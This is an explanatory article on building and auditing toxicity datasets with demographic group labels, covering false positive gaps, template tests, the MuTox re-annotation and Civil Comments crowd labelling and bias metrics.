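# Building toxicity datasets for fairness evaluation: group labels, annotation process and release

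## What a toxicity dataset records and why group labels are needed

A toxicity dataset is a collection of texts or recordings that people have labelled as toxic or not toxic. Toxic language is typically language that people consider offensive, threatening or harmful, though the makers of each dataset define it more exactly in their guidelines. Developers use these datasets to build and test classifiers, which are programs that detect toxic language. Websites run classifiers on readers' comments, and AI companies run them on the text their models produce.

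Some datasets also record which demographic groups each sample (one labelled text or audio clip) mentions. Researchers can use that second label to check whether a classifier mistakes harmless talk about groups such as Muslims or gay people for abuse. Classifiers have made this mistake for about a decade, and the usual overall scores can hide it.

### From labels to flags

Annotators read or listen to each sample and label it by answering a question, such as whether it contains toxicity. Developers use most of the labelled samples for training and hold back the rest for testing. During training, a program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output for each sample comes close to the human label. Developers then run the finished classifier on the test data and count how often its output matches the labels. Because human labels are used for both training and testing, the test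 will not reveal a mistake that runs through both sets of labels.

Most classifiers output a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every sample that scores above it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) describes three ways operators use these scores: a human moderator sees the score and decides, humans review only the cases close to the threshold, or the site deletes flagged comments automatically. A wrong flag does the most harm in the last arrangement, because no human checks the comment.

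The toxicity label records whether a sample is toxic, and the group label records which demographic groups it mentions. "You are an idiot" is toxic but mentions no group, while "My neighbour is Jewish" mentions a group but is harmless. A group mention is any reference to a demographic group or one of its members, hostile or not, so it is a broader category than the target, which is the group or person that a toxic sample attacks. The classifier does not need the group label to score a sample, but an auditor needs it to sort the test samples by group and compute the error rate for each. Because the label describes what a sample is about and not who produced it, it cannot by itself reveal a bias against, for example, speakers of a particular dialect.

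### The false positive rate and the gap it can hide

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic samples that a classifier flags as toxic. Suppose a test set has 1,000 non-toxic samples, 200 that mention a group and 800 that don't.

| Harmless samples | Number | Wrongly flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a group | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Mention no group | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |

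A developer who sees only the bottom row sees a 7% false positive rate and has no reason to suspect that people who mention a group are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The overall rate is a weighted average, so the rarer these mentions are, the less they affect it. If only 20 of the 1,000 samples mentioned a group, the same two error rates would average 5.2%. Changing the threshold or the overall metric would not reveal the gap. To measure it, somebody has to record which samples mention a group.

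Auditors express the gap as a difference (here 10 percentage points) or as a ratio. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, divide a group's false positive rate by the rate for the whole dataset, so that 1 means parity. In the example, this ratio is 15/7, or about 2.1. They prefer the ratio because it still shows a disparity when all the rates are small.

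Both measures depend on accurate labels. Suppose 10 of the 30 flagged samples in the top row were toxic but the annotators had labelled them harmless. The classifier would then have wrongly flagged 20 of 190 harmless samples, or 10.5%, and almost half of the apparent gap would come from annotation errors. Sample size also limits precision. With 200 samples, the 15% rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points either side, and splitting those samples among several religions or ethnic groups soon leaves too few in each to support many conclusions.

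### How the problem came to light

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for this kind of audit. Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse, used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue over articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of the discussion. The team trained a convolutional neural network, a common design for text at the time, on these labels. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

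The team traced the fault to the frequency of certain words in toxic comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and "homosexual" in 0.8% and 0.2%. "Atheist" and "heterosexual" were not overrepresented in toxic comments. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, so the figures for "gay" imply that more than half of the comments containing the word were toxic. A model that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will therefore be right more often than not on its training data, which contains too few harmless uses to correct the error. The classifier would have been biased even if every toxicity label had been accurate.

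An ordinary test set was poorly suited to measuring this. At a frequency of 0.5%, only about 160 of the team's 31,866 held-out comments would contain "gay", and fewer than half of those would be harmless. The team therefore generated test sentences by inserting each of 51 hand-listed identity terms into sentence templates they had written. "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything" was labelled non-toxic whatever the term, and "I hate all ⟨identity⟩" was labelled toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The sentences needed no annotation because the template determined the toxicity label and the inserted term served as the group label.

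To sum up the bias in one number, the team computed the false positive rate for the whole template set, FPR, and for the sentences containing each term *t*, FPRₜ, and added up the absolute differences:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A classifier that erred equally often on every term would score 0. The measure needs a threshold, which was set for each model so that false positives and false negatives (toxic samples the model fails to flag) were equally frequent on the ordinary test set.

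To supply the missing harmless examples, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They assumed that published encyclopedia text is not toxic, and when they had 1,000 such passages labelled, 99.5% were judged non-toxic. They also matched the additions to comment length, because toxic comments tended to be short and the network was sensitive to length. As a control, they trained another version of the network with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

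The targeted additions reduced the equality difference from 74.13 to 52.94, while the random ones raised it slightly, to 77.72. Each of the 51 terms can add at most 1 to the sum, so a single model could not exceed 51, and the published figures appear to pool the ten training runs of each version. If so, the average term's distance from the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The comparison with random additions is fairly convincing evidence that the balance of examples was a cause of the bias. But the equality difference fell by less than a third, which suggests that there were other causes or that 4,620 passages were too few.

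Jigsaw later used the technique in Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service that became a standard research tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 29 of them, researchers used its scores to filter training text for language models, which removed any harmless speech it wrongly flagged from the training data. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

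Commercial moderation services still had this problem in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five of them and found that they over-flagged content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. The worst result came from Google's text moderation service, which flagged 385 of 400 samples about Jewish people. Only 200 of the samples were toxic, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The samples came from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, so the figure may not carry over to real comments. On ToxiGen as a whole, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless samples, but it missed three quarters of the toxic ones, so its low false positive rate is no great achievement.

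### Why templates and word lists fall short

Template sets are cheap to build and tidy, and they remain in use, but a classifier can do well on them without doing well on real speech. OpenAI trained its moderation service partly on template-like sentences. When Proebsting and colleagues ran that service on Jigsaw's template set, it produced essentially no excess false positives for seven of nine identity groups (the exceptions were LGBT and straight people). For text about non-Christian religions, the false positive rate on the templates was a tenth of the template set's overall rate. In a larger pool that included the templates but consisted mostly of comments and posts written by people, the rate for such text was 2.19 times the pool's overall rate.

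Jigsaw's own researchers had found the same discrepancy. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) compared an early Perspective model with a later one that included the remedy. They measured how often a harmless sentence containing a given term scored as less toxic than a toxic sentence without it. On templates, the figure for "homosexual" rose from 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance, to 0.91. On real comments of all lengths, the two models differed much less, and the real comments revealed more bias overall than the templates.

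An advantage of templates over real text is that everything except the identity term stays fixed. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used this to test four current language models on HateCheck, a published suite of hate speech tests. Across the suite, one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When they compared only templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 wrong flags were on reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group use among themselves without hostility, and the suite contains these for only some groups.

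Wang and Song conclude, persuasively, that the raw gap came mostly from the make-up of the benchmark. But some groups reclaim slurs and others do not, and a person who loses a post for using a reclaimed slur is harmed just as much if the identity term did not cause the removal. The controlled comparison isolates the effect of the term, but real samples with group labels are needed to measure how often a classifier will suppress harmless talk about a group in practice.

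In the same experiment, one model made the opposite error, missing hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. All four models had scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless statements that a model classifies correctly. Evaluators therefore need group labels to find missed abuse as much as to find wrong flags.

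Searching real text for listed terms is a cheaper way to get group labels, but it misses text that refers to a group in other words. Borkan and colleagues give the examples "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god". *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, includes a harmless sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out to one's parents. Two of the three models shown, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged it. The sentence contains no identity term, so a search for "gay" or "lesbian" would miss this kind of false positive.

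Word lists also match text that doesn't mention a group, because words like "black", "white" and "straight" have other ordinary meanings. Dixon and colleagues named such words as a limit of their method. Proebsting and colleagues dropped "black" from their list, which avoids false matches but misses mentions of Black people that use the word.

Some evidence supports using term lists. Proebsting and colleagues compiled theirs largely from Wikipedia and found that they agreed with human identity labels on 93% to 99.8% of comments, depending on the group. But the top figure is for straight people, whom annotators had marked in only about 0.3% of the comments, so a program that never assigned the label would have scored 99.7%. For men, the lists disagreed with the annotators on 7% of comments, though only about 11% mentioned men. Term lists may be accurate enough for comparing large groups across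 half a million texts, but they are a weak basis for an audit that relies on a few hundred samples.

Real samples therefore have to be read and labelled, and researchers have proposed four ways to do this. A small team can label the samples and discuss the hard cases, as Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) did for the speech dataset MuTox in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*. A large crowd can label them and the dataset's makers can combine the answers, as in Jigsaw's Civil Comments. The makers can also keep every annotator's judgement separate, or have language models do the labelling. Advocates of these methods disagree over what counts as a group mention, whether to label a recording or its transcript, how much to document about the annotators, and what to release.

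## A small team that discusses the hard cases

An audit set can be small, but its labels have to be accurate, because a few wrong ones can distort the gap it is meant to measure. Advocates of a small team argue that a few informed annotators with time to check one another's work and discuss disagreements will make fewer mistakes than strangers who each see a sample once.

Their best argument is that discussion lets annotators share knowledge that only one of them has. Suppose three people label a clip in which a man threatens to kill an enemy, and only one of them recognises it as a line from the Bible. In a majority vote, the other two would outvote that person. If the three talk, the one who knows the passage can say so, and the others can change their minds for a good reason. Discussion also reveals cases where everybody understood the words the same way but applied different standards,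 and the team can then write a rule.

When Bell and colleagues added group labels to the speech dataset MuTox, they modelled the labels on those of Civil Comments but did the annotation themselves because they did not trust a crowd with the ambiguous cases.

### MuTox and the 1,954 samples

*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of short speech recordings in 30 languages, made by researchers at Meta. It has about 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and about 4,000 in each of the other languages, mostly taken from the web. The clips last from 2 to 8 seconds, because annotators had found shorter ones hard to understand and the researchers thought longer ones contained too much to judge at once. To find enough toxic speech, the researchers ran a text classifier on automatic transcripts and picked many of the clips it scored as toxic. Professional annotators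 then labelled 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish ones as toxic, a category that covers profanity, hate speech, pornographic language, and violent or bullying language. The annotators did not record group mentions.

Bell and colleagues re-annotated 1,954 of these clips, which they call the English and Spanish test partitions. The clips probably come from the development ("dev") split instead. Costa-jussà and colleagues list more than 2,900 test clips per language, but they also list a smaller split of 973 English and 981 Spanish clips, which adds up to exactly 1,954. Their table has the heading "Devtest" for both this split and a larger one, but their results put the devtest split at 1,945 English and 1,960 Spanish clips, so the smaller one must be the dev split. The confusion may come from the released file, which has partitions called train, dev and devtest but none called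 test, according to the copy of its documentation on DagsHub. The name doesn't affect the quality of the new labels, but developers normally use a development split to adjust a classifier, so MuTox's own classifier may do slightly better on these clips than on new ones.

The English splits add up to 19,453 clips, exactly the number that the original annotators had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The 547 English clips they had marked "Cannot say" are in none of the splits, and the Spanish figures fit the same pattern to within one clip. The 1,954 samples, 357 of which the original annotators had labelled toxic, therefore seem to be clips they thought they could decide.

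### The procedure

Six people did the new annotation, three for each language. All were authors of the paper and had a native or near-native command of the language they worked in. They first labelled 20 samples as a pilot to find faults in the interface and the guidelines, then threw those labels away.

In Stage 1, each annotator labelled all of the samples in their language, about 950 of them. At 30 to 45 seconds a sample, this took each person between 8 and 12 hours. For each sample, they listened to the clip and answered "Does the audio contain toxicity?" with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say". "Cannot say" was for audio that was unclear, cut off or dependent on missing context. They then recorded any group mentions and corrected the transcript, which the interface had hidden until that point. The annotators met often during this stage to discuss problem cases and refine the guidelines.

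For Stage 2, the team computed the majority vote for each sample. Each annotator then reviewed the results alone and flagged every majority label they disagreed with. Labels that nobody flagged became final. Samples on which all three annotators had answered differently went to discussion automatically.

In Stage 3, the three annotators for each language went through the flagged samples together. Whoever had flagged a sample explained why, and the group talked until they agreed on a label or accepted that they could not.

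A sample could therefore end up with one of four labels: "Yes", "No", "Cannot say" or "No consensus". The last two both mean the sample has no usable verdict. "Cannot say" means the annotators agree that nobody could decide from the clip, perhaps because the answer depends on who is speaking to whom. "No consensus" means they disagree, though each may be sure of their own answer. A longer recording might settle a "Cannot say", but it would do little for a "No consensus" if the annotators draw the line in different places. That kind of disagreement needs a more exact rule or a dataset that keeps both opinions. Majority voting usually hides the difference between the two labels, because two votes for "No" and one for "Yes" produce the same result whatever the reason for the split.

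### How often the annotators agreed

| Toxicity answers after Stage 1 | Share | Samples (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 66% | 1,290 |
| Two the same | 32% | 625 |
| All three different | 2% | 39 |

With only three possible answers, complete disagreement meant that one annotator said "Yes", one said "No" and one said "Cannot say". About 7% of the samples, or roughly 137, went to discussion. At the end, 40 samples were labelled "Cannot say" and 8 were labelled "No consensus".

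The final discussion can have changed at most 137 labels. The other 93% of the samples kept the majority label, so most of the dataset is a three-person majority vote that each annotator has looked over. Bell and colleagues do not report how many of the 137 labels changed in Stage 3. Even a few dozen changes could matter to an audit, though, because a classifier's false positives are likely to be hardest to judge on the disputed samples.

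The flags are harder to interpret because the record does not show why an outvoted annotator left a sample unflagged. One annotator was outvoted in about 625 samples, and at most 137 samples were flagged, so in at least three quarters of the splits the outvoted annotator saw the majority label and did not flag the sample. Many of these splits may have been slips that the annotator recognized on a second look, and some may have been real differences of opinion that the annotator did not think worth discussing.

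The team found 48 samples with no clear answer, even though the clips that the original annotators had marked "Cannot say" had apparently already been removed from the set. Either the team noticed doubts that the first annotators had missed, or it needed more certainty before committing to an answer.

### A possible joke, two Bible passages and a monster

In one English clip the speaker announces "a talk, you and me" and then calls the listeners "fuckers". The annotators could not tell whether this was a joke, and agreed on "Cannot say". The MuTox definition they were using counts profanity as toxic and makes no exception for jokes. They labelled a Spanish clip toxic for profanity because the speaker called the human race "shitty". In the English clip they gave the speaker's intention more weight than the written definition does. That may well be the better judgement, but another team using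 the same definition could reasonably have labelled the clip toxic.

A second English clip shows why such decisions matter for fairness. The speaker says that "you just gotta stop being gay" for God to approve. The annotators disagreed at first about whether this was the speaker's own opinion or a report of what other people say, and they eventually labelled it toxic. If the speaker was mocking the idea, a classifier that flags the clip is making the kind of mistake the audit is meant to find, but the audit will count the flag as correct because the clip is labelled toxic.

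The annotators noticed that many clips came from Bible readings or sermons. In one Spanish clip, the speaker demands that the wicked people of Gibeah be handed over "so that we can kill them". The annotators labelled it toxic, even though the passage is recognisable. Another clip is Goliath's challenge to the Israelites, where he says that if he kills their champion, they will become his people's servants. The annotators reached no consensus on it, according to the paper's table of examples. They had agreed that a description of violence, for example in a news report, was not toxic, but this evidently did not settle how to label a threat read aloud from scripture.

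The third Spanish example is a fragment about somebody who "created this monster in the Middle East". "Monstruo" could refer to a state, an armed group or a single person. According to the paper's text, the annotators failed to reach consensus on this clip because they could not tell what the word referred to, but the table lists the clip as toxic. One of the two must be wrong. If the table swapped the labels of two Spanish examples, the Goliath clip is the one labelled toxic, and the two Bible passages received the same label after all. Readers can check the released labels, because the paper gives the clips' identifiers. The stated reason would also fit "Cannot say" better than "No consensus", since the annotators' problem was missing information. The two labels have distinct meanings, but a team may sometimes confuse them during a discussion.

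### Iterate and refine

Bell and colleagues end with three recommendations for people who build speech toxicity datasets: annotators should judge the audio first, they should keep discussing and revising their guidelines ("iterate and refine"), and humans should stay involved in the labelling. The team also labelled group mentions, reviewed the labels in stages and released them, but they don't formally recommend these steps.

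The argument for revising guidelines is that nobody can foresee what the samples will contain. For instance, the annotators had decided that a proper name counts as a gender mention if it indicates gender, but they then encountered so many religious clips that they had to discuss at length whether religious figures have a gender. A rule from such a discussion applies to every later clip of the same kind, and people outside the team can read it and object to it. The result of a majority vote doesn't show that annotators disagreed. Bell and colleagues add that crowd workers usually label in a single pass, so a project that relies on them may dismiss such disagreements as noise.

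When the guidelines are revised, labels assigned before the change still follow the old rules. Stage 2 partly corrects this, since each annotator reviews every sample once the guidelines have matured. But they only check whether the majority label is acceptable, which is less demanding than labelling the sample again.

Whether rules can help depends partly on why annotators disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labelled posts and highlighted the words that led them to their label. For posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, the researchers compared the highlights of pairs of annotators who chose different labels. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of words both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. The index was at least 0.3 in 73% of these pairs and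 at least 0.5 in 58%. Annotators who disagreed on the label overlapped in their highlights about as much as those who agreed. Some pairs highlighted identical words and still chose different labels.

These annotators seem to have noticed the same things in the posts but applied different thresholds, so more careful reading probably wouldn't have resolved their disagreement. A written rule can set a shared threshold, which is a reason to "iterate and refine". But the team chooses that threshold, and a different team might choose another. Bell and colleagues concede that "there is rarely a single, definitive answer". Shared rules mainly make a team's labels more consistent.

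The value of this approach depends on the dataset's purpose. In *Web(er) of Hate*, a survey of 135 hate speech datasets, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) distinguish prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply a standard set by someone else, from descriptive ones, under which they give their own opinions. They consider small, hand-picked groups better suited to prescriptive guidelines, because training and discussion make it easier to hold everyone to one standard. Such groups suit an audit of a classifier against a stated policy, but are poorly suited to studying how people in general react to a comment, where the variety of answers is part of the finding.

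### What studies of deliberation have found

Few dataset makers settle annotators' disagreements through discussion. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 48 datasets used majority rule, 27 used extra annotators and 8 used meetings. Wang and colleagues call meetings a more robust method that deserves wider use, but this is a reasoned opinion, since they did not measure annotation quality.

The most encouraging experiment comes from outside toxicity research. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), people answered factual questions alone, then debated them in small groups and agreed on estimates. The average of four group estimates was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 individual estimates. Combining answers without deliberation reduced the error by less than 3%, however many were combined. No simple rule for combining the members' answers could explain the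 groups' accuracy, so exchanging arguments probably helped.

This result is hard to apply to toxicity labels for two reasons. First, the questions had known answers, so a participant with a good argument could bring the group closer to the truth. When people disagree about a threshold, there may be no correct answer to find. Second, the experimenters averaged several independent groups, which evened out each group's quirks. The MuTox samples had only one group per language, so if that group settled on an odd rule, nothing in the procedure would correct it.

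Chen and Zhang tested deliberation on toxicity ratings themselves. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, used 50 short comments from Wikipedia talk pages and recruited crowd workers to rate them. Each worker marked a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity, meaning how unsure individual workers were. Disagreement depends on how far the ranges overlap. On a scale of length 1, two ranges placed at random would overlap to a certain extent anyway, and wide ranges more than narrow ones, so the formula subtracts the overlap expected by chance:

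Disagreement = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (overlapᵢⱼ − widthⱼ)

Here N is the number of workers, overlapᵢⱼ is the share of worker i's range that lies inside worker j's, and widthⱼ is the width of worker j's range. Suppose one worker accepts ratings from 0.2 to 0.4 and another from 0.3 to 0.7. Half of the first range lies inside the second, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. A quarter of the second lies inside the first, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. Disagreement is then −(0.1 + 0.05)/2 = −0.075, so the workers agree slightly more than chance would predict.

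Other workers discussed the comments in groups of two or three and wrote guidelines to prevent similar disagreements in future. Chen and Zhang added five of these guidelines to the instructions, such as "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic", and had new workers rate the comments. The new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the 10% of comments with the most disagreement. They had no significant effect across all 50 comments, where average disagreement rose slightly. In a separate condition, workers saw each comment along with the one it replied to, which reduced ambiguity by 25.7% on the 10% of comments that had been most ambiguous.

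The reduction in disagreement is modest and rests on only five comments, a tenth of the 50. Comments chosen for their extreme disagreement would also tend to show less of it when annotated again, even without new guidelines. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the same five comments.

The experiment tests "iterate and refine" more closely than it tests discussion, because the workers who used the guidelines had not taken part in the conversations that produced them. A rule may mean more to people who argued over it, so the benefit could be larger within a team. The results also support the MuTox practice of sending only disputed samples to discussion and separating "Cannot say" from "No consensus". When a sample lacks context, adding context helps, but further discussion probably does not. For the MuTox clips, that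 would mean using recordings longer than 8 seconds, as Bell and colleagues suggest.

Discussion might also train annotators to label later samples better on their own. In the *Cicero* (2018) experiments, crowd workers argued over tasks that had correct answers and then took a short test alone. On a task about identifying relations in sentences, workers who had discussed their answers got 73.9% right, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. On a word game, the figures were 52.0% and 46.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the relations test had four questions while the word game test had one.

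### Group pressure and the missing comparison

Neither these experiments nor the MuTox re-annotation shows that a team's labels after discussion are better than its majority vote. Bell and colleagues already have the data to publish a partial comparison of the final labels with the Stage 1 majority votes. They could also compare the final labels with the original professional annotators' labels on the same clips. Either comparison would show how many labels changed, but not whether they improved, because there are no correct labels to check them against. A better test would have two separate teams label the same samples. If the two teams' labels matched more often after discussion than before, discussion would at least be making the labels depend less on who assigned them.

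Without such a test, it is hard to tell how often annotators were persuaded and how often they merely gave in. In Stage 2, they saw which label had won before deciding whether to object, and anyone who objected had to defend the objection in a meeting. They were also colleagues of unequal rank. The paper marks six of its nine authors as core contributors, two of them also as senior authors, and says that all the annotators were core contributors. There were six annotators, so the two senior authors apparently labelled samples and took part in the discussions. A junior researcher may find it awkward to keep disagreeing with a senior one over a three-second clip. As a simple precaution, each annotator could relabel the disputed samples without seeing the vote, and the team could keep those labels alongside the final ones.

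The annotators also knew what the labels were for and expected a classifier with access to the audio to produce fewer false positives. They judged the clips by ear, so in doubtful cases they might have leaned towards the interpretation that the tone of voice supported. This could favour a classifier that also processes the audio. Nothing in the paper suggests that they did this deliberately. As authors, they also had good reason to be careful, since they knew the definitions well and put their names to the result. But it would have been safer if at least one of the three annotators had been an outsider who had not heard the hypothesis.

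Discussion cannot supply knowledge that everyone on the team lacks. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which annotators with lived experience of a topic saw it differently from graduate students without that experience. The paper also reports that consulting one another helped its own hate speech annotators understand each other's views. The main purpose of the consultation was to learn why people disagreed. On present evidence, discussion is more likely to achieve this modest aim than to find the right label.

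### A recent dataset labelled in this way

Research teams still use this method, often in a simpler form. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied arguments about AI on Reddit. Three team members, each with at least three years' experience researching online toxicity, independently labelled all 766 posts using the same preliminary guidelines. They then met to discuss borderline cases, refined the categories for whom or what a post attacked, and resolved their remaining disagreements through discussion. They labelled 112 of the posts as toxic.

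The three did not confer until they had finished labelling, so their initial agreement is easier to interpret than that of the MuTox annotators, who were already meeting during Stage 1. On posts from communities devoted to the conflict over AI, the three reached a kappa of 0.69 for toxicity. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bell and colleagues give only percentages. All three MuTox annotators agreed on 66% of the samples and exactly two agreed on another 32%, so two annotators picked at random gave the same answer on about 77%. With three possible answers, their kappa can be at most about 0.66. It would be about 0.4 if they said "Yes" to 18% of the samples, as the original annotators had, and "Cannot say" to 5%. Short fragments of speech were probably much harder to label than whole Reddit posts, even though the MuTox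 annotators could confer.

Both teams labeled few samples because the work is slow. At the MuTox annotators' pace, labeling all 40,000 English and Spanish clips three times would take 1,000 to 1,500 hours, not counting review or discussion. Zhang and colleagues had more than 335,000 posts to label, and used their 766 labeled posts to choose a language model that labeled the rest.

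## Large crowds and what their numbers buy

Most comments mention no demographic group, and a particular group may appear in fewer than one in a hundred. A small team that labels one or two thousand samples may find only ten about transgender people, too few to measure an error rate. Advocates of crowd labelling prefer to label far more samples, even though each gets less thought. They add that having several people label each sample separately guards against one annotator's carelessness or prejudice.

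Civil Comments is the best example of a dataset labelled by a large crowd. Its text comes from a commenting plugin of the same name, which about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. When the plugin closed, its makers left the public comments in an open archive. Jigsaw had crowd workers label about 1.8 million of them for toxicity and 450,000 for the groups they mention. Borkan and colleagues presented the dataset in 2019.

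### The questions and the stored answers

Annotators rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic" without seeing the comment it replied to. Jigsaw stored the toxicity label as the fraction of annotators who found the comment toxic, so anyone who needs a yes-or-no label has to choose a cut-off. In the public competition for which Jigsaw released the data, a comment counted as toxic at 0.5 or above, according to Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, so a comment that two of four annotators found toxic was labelled toxic. The released table gives the number of annotators for each comment but has no column for "Hard to Say", so it does not show the kind of doubt that the MuTox annotators could record as "Cannot say".

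Annotators answered separate questions about identity, such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", and ticked every group that applied. The released data has 24 options under gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. The dataset is useful for audits because these questions were separate from the toxicity question. If Jigsaw had asked only whether a comment attacked a group, the harmless comments would have no group label.

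Few comments mention an identity group, so Jigsaw used models trained on earlier rounds of identity labels to preselect some of the comments for identity labelling. This saved a lot of work, but the resulting subset does not show how often people mention each group. It probably also underrepresents indirect mentions, which such models are more likely to miss.

The identity columns are blank for the other comments. The first record in the released table has four toxicity annotators, no identity annotators and no value for any group. A blank means that no annotator checked for mentions of a group, unlike a zero, which means that annotators checked and found none. An auditor who turns blanks into zeros will put many comments about gay or Muslim people into the "no group" comparison and may understate the gap.

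### Toxicity rates by group

Borkan and colleagues give the number of comments and the toxic share for several groups. The last column follows from those two figures.

| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic | Harmless (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% | 46,100 |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% | 37,800 |
| Homosexuality | 10,997 | 28.4% | 7,900 |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% | 1,970 |
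| Heterosexuality | 1,291 | 22.8% | 1,000 |
| All comments, with or without a group | 1,804,875 | 8.0% | 1,660,000 |

Comments that mention homosexuality are three and a half times as likely to be toxic as comments in general. Some of that difference is surely due to abuse, and some may come from annotators who mistook harmless mentions for insults. The rate for heterosexuality is also high, so the difference may be partly because arguments about sexuality of any kind turn hostile. Even so, almost three quarters of the comments that mention homosexuality are harmless, so a classifier that treated the mention as proof of toxicity would usually be wrong.

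### Three ways to rank comments wrongly

A false positive rate depends on the threshold, which differs from site to site. Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that need no threshold and do not change just because one group's comments are toxic more often. They based these measures on the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

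For a group *g*, they divide the test set into four piles. D_g⁻ and D_g⁺ are the harmless and toxic comments that mention the group, and D⁻ and D⁺ are the harmless and toxic comments in the "background", meaning the rest of the data. With *s* for the score of a comment drawn at random from a pile, the three measures are:

| Measure | Definition | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(s(D_g⁻) < s(D_g⁺)) | The classifier confuses harmless and toxic comments about the group |
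| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(s(D_g⁻) < s(D⁺)) | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(s(D⁻) < s(D_g⁺)) | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so missed abuse is likely |

Suppose two harmless comments about a group score 0.3 and 0.6, and two toxic background comments score 0.5 and 0.9. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. Each pair contains one comment from each set, so the sizes of the sets do not affect the expected result.

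The early Perspective model shows why one metric is not enough. On template sentences with the word "homosexual", its Subgroup AUC was 0.98 and its BNSP AUC 1.0, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43. The model separated harmless sentences about homosexuality from toxic ones, but it scored the harmless ones so high that they outranked toxic sentences about other people more often than not, so no single threshold could have worked for both groups.

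These measures miss a shift in scores that is too small to change the order. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same toxicity label:

Average equality gap = ½ − P(background comment scores higher than group comment)

The gap in toxicity scores between comments about a group and background comments is 0 if neither set tends to score higher, and 0.5 if every comment about the group outscores every background comment. For harmless "homosexual" templates, Jigsaw's remedy of adding harmless training examples raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91 but lowered this gap only from 0.50 to 0.45. A harmless sentence with the word still outscored a harmless sentence without it about 95% of the time. A site with a low removal threshold could still have removed more harmless comments from people who used the word than from others.

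The main argument for labelling real comments at this scale is the bias they exposed. On the templates, the later model had a Subgroup AUC of at least 0.99 for each of the 20 worst-performing terms. On Civil Comments, the values were lower and varied more between groups. The bias towards toxicity was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people. Among short comments, the remedy improved results for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

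Some of the extra bias may come from the labels. The templates' labels are known to be correct, but crowd labels contain mistakes, and a mislabelled comment lowers the AUC of even a perfect classifier. If annotators make more mistakes on comments about some groups, those groups will appear to suffer more bias.

### What several votes add to one comment

Later in 2019, Jigsaw released the individual annotations behind the fractions. VentureBeat reported that they came from almost 9,000 people. Most comments had 3 to 10 annotators, but a few had up to thousands, which Jigsaw attributed to its sampling and its methods for improving accuracy. Jigsaw hoped that researchers would train models to predict how likely a person is to find a comment toxic. If 7 of 10 annotators called a comment toxic, the model might predict 70%.

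For a single comment, the share of annotators who call it toxic is a rough estimate. If 7 out of 10 do, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way. The yes-or-no label is also less reliable with fewer annotators. Under Jigsaw's cut-off of 0.5, a comment that 40% of all possible annotators would call toxic has a 52% chance of being labelled toxic with four annotators and a 37% chance with ten. With the individual votes, researchers can at least see which labels are this unreliable.

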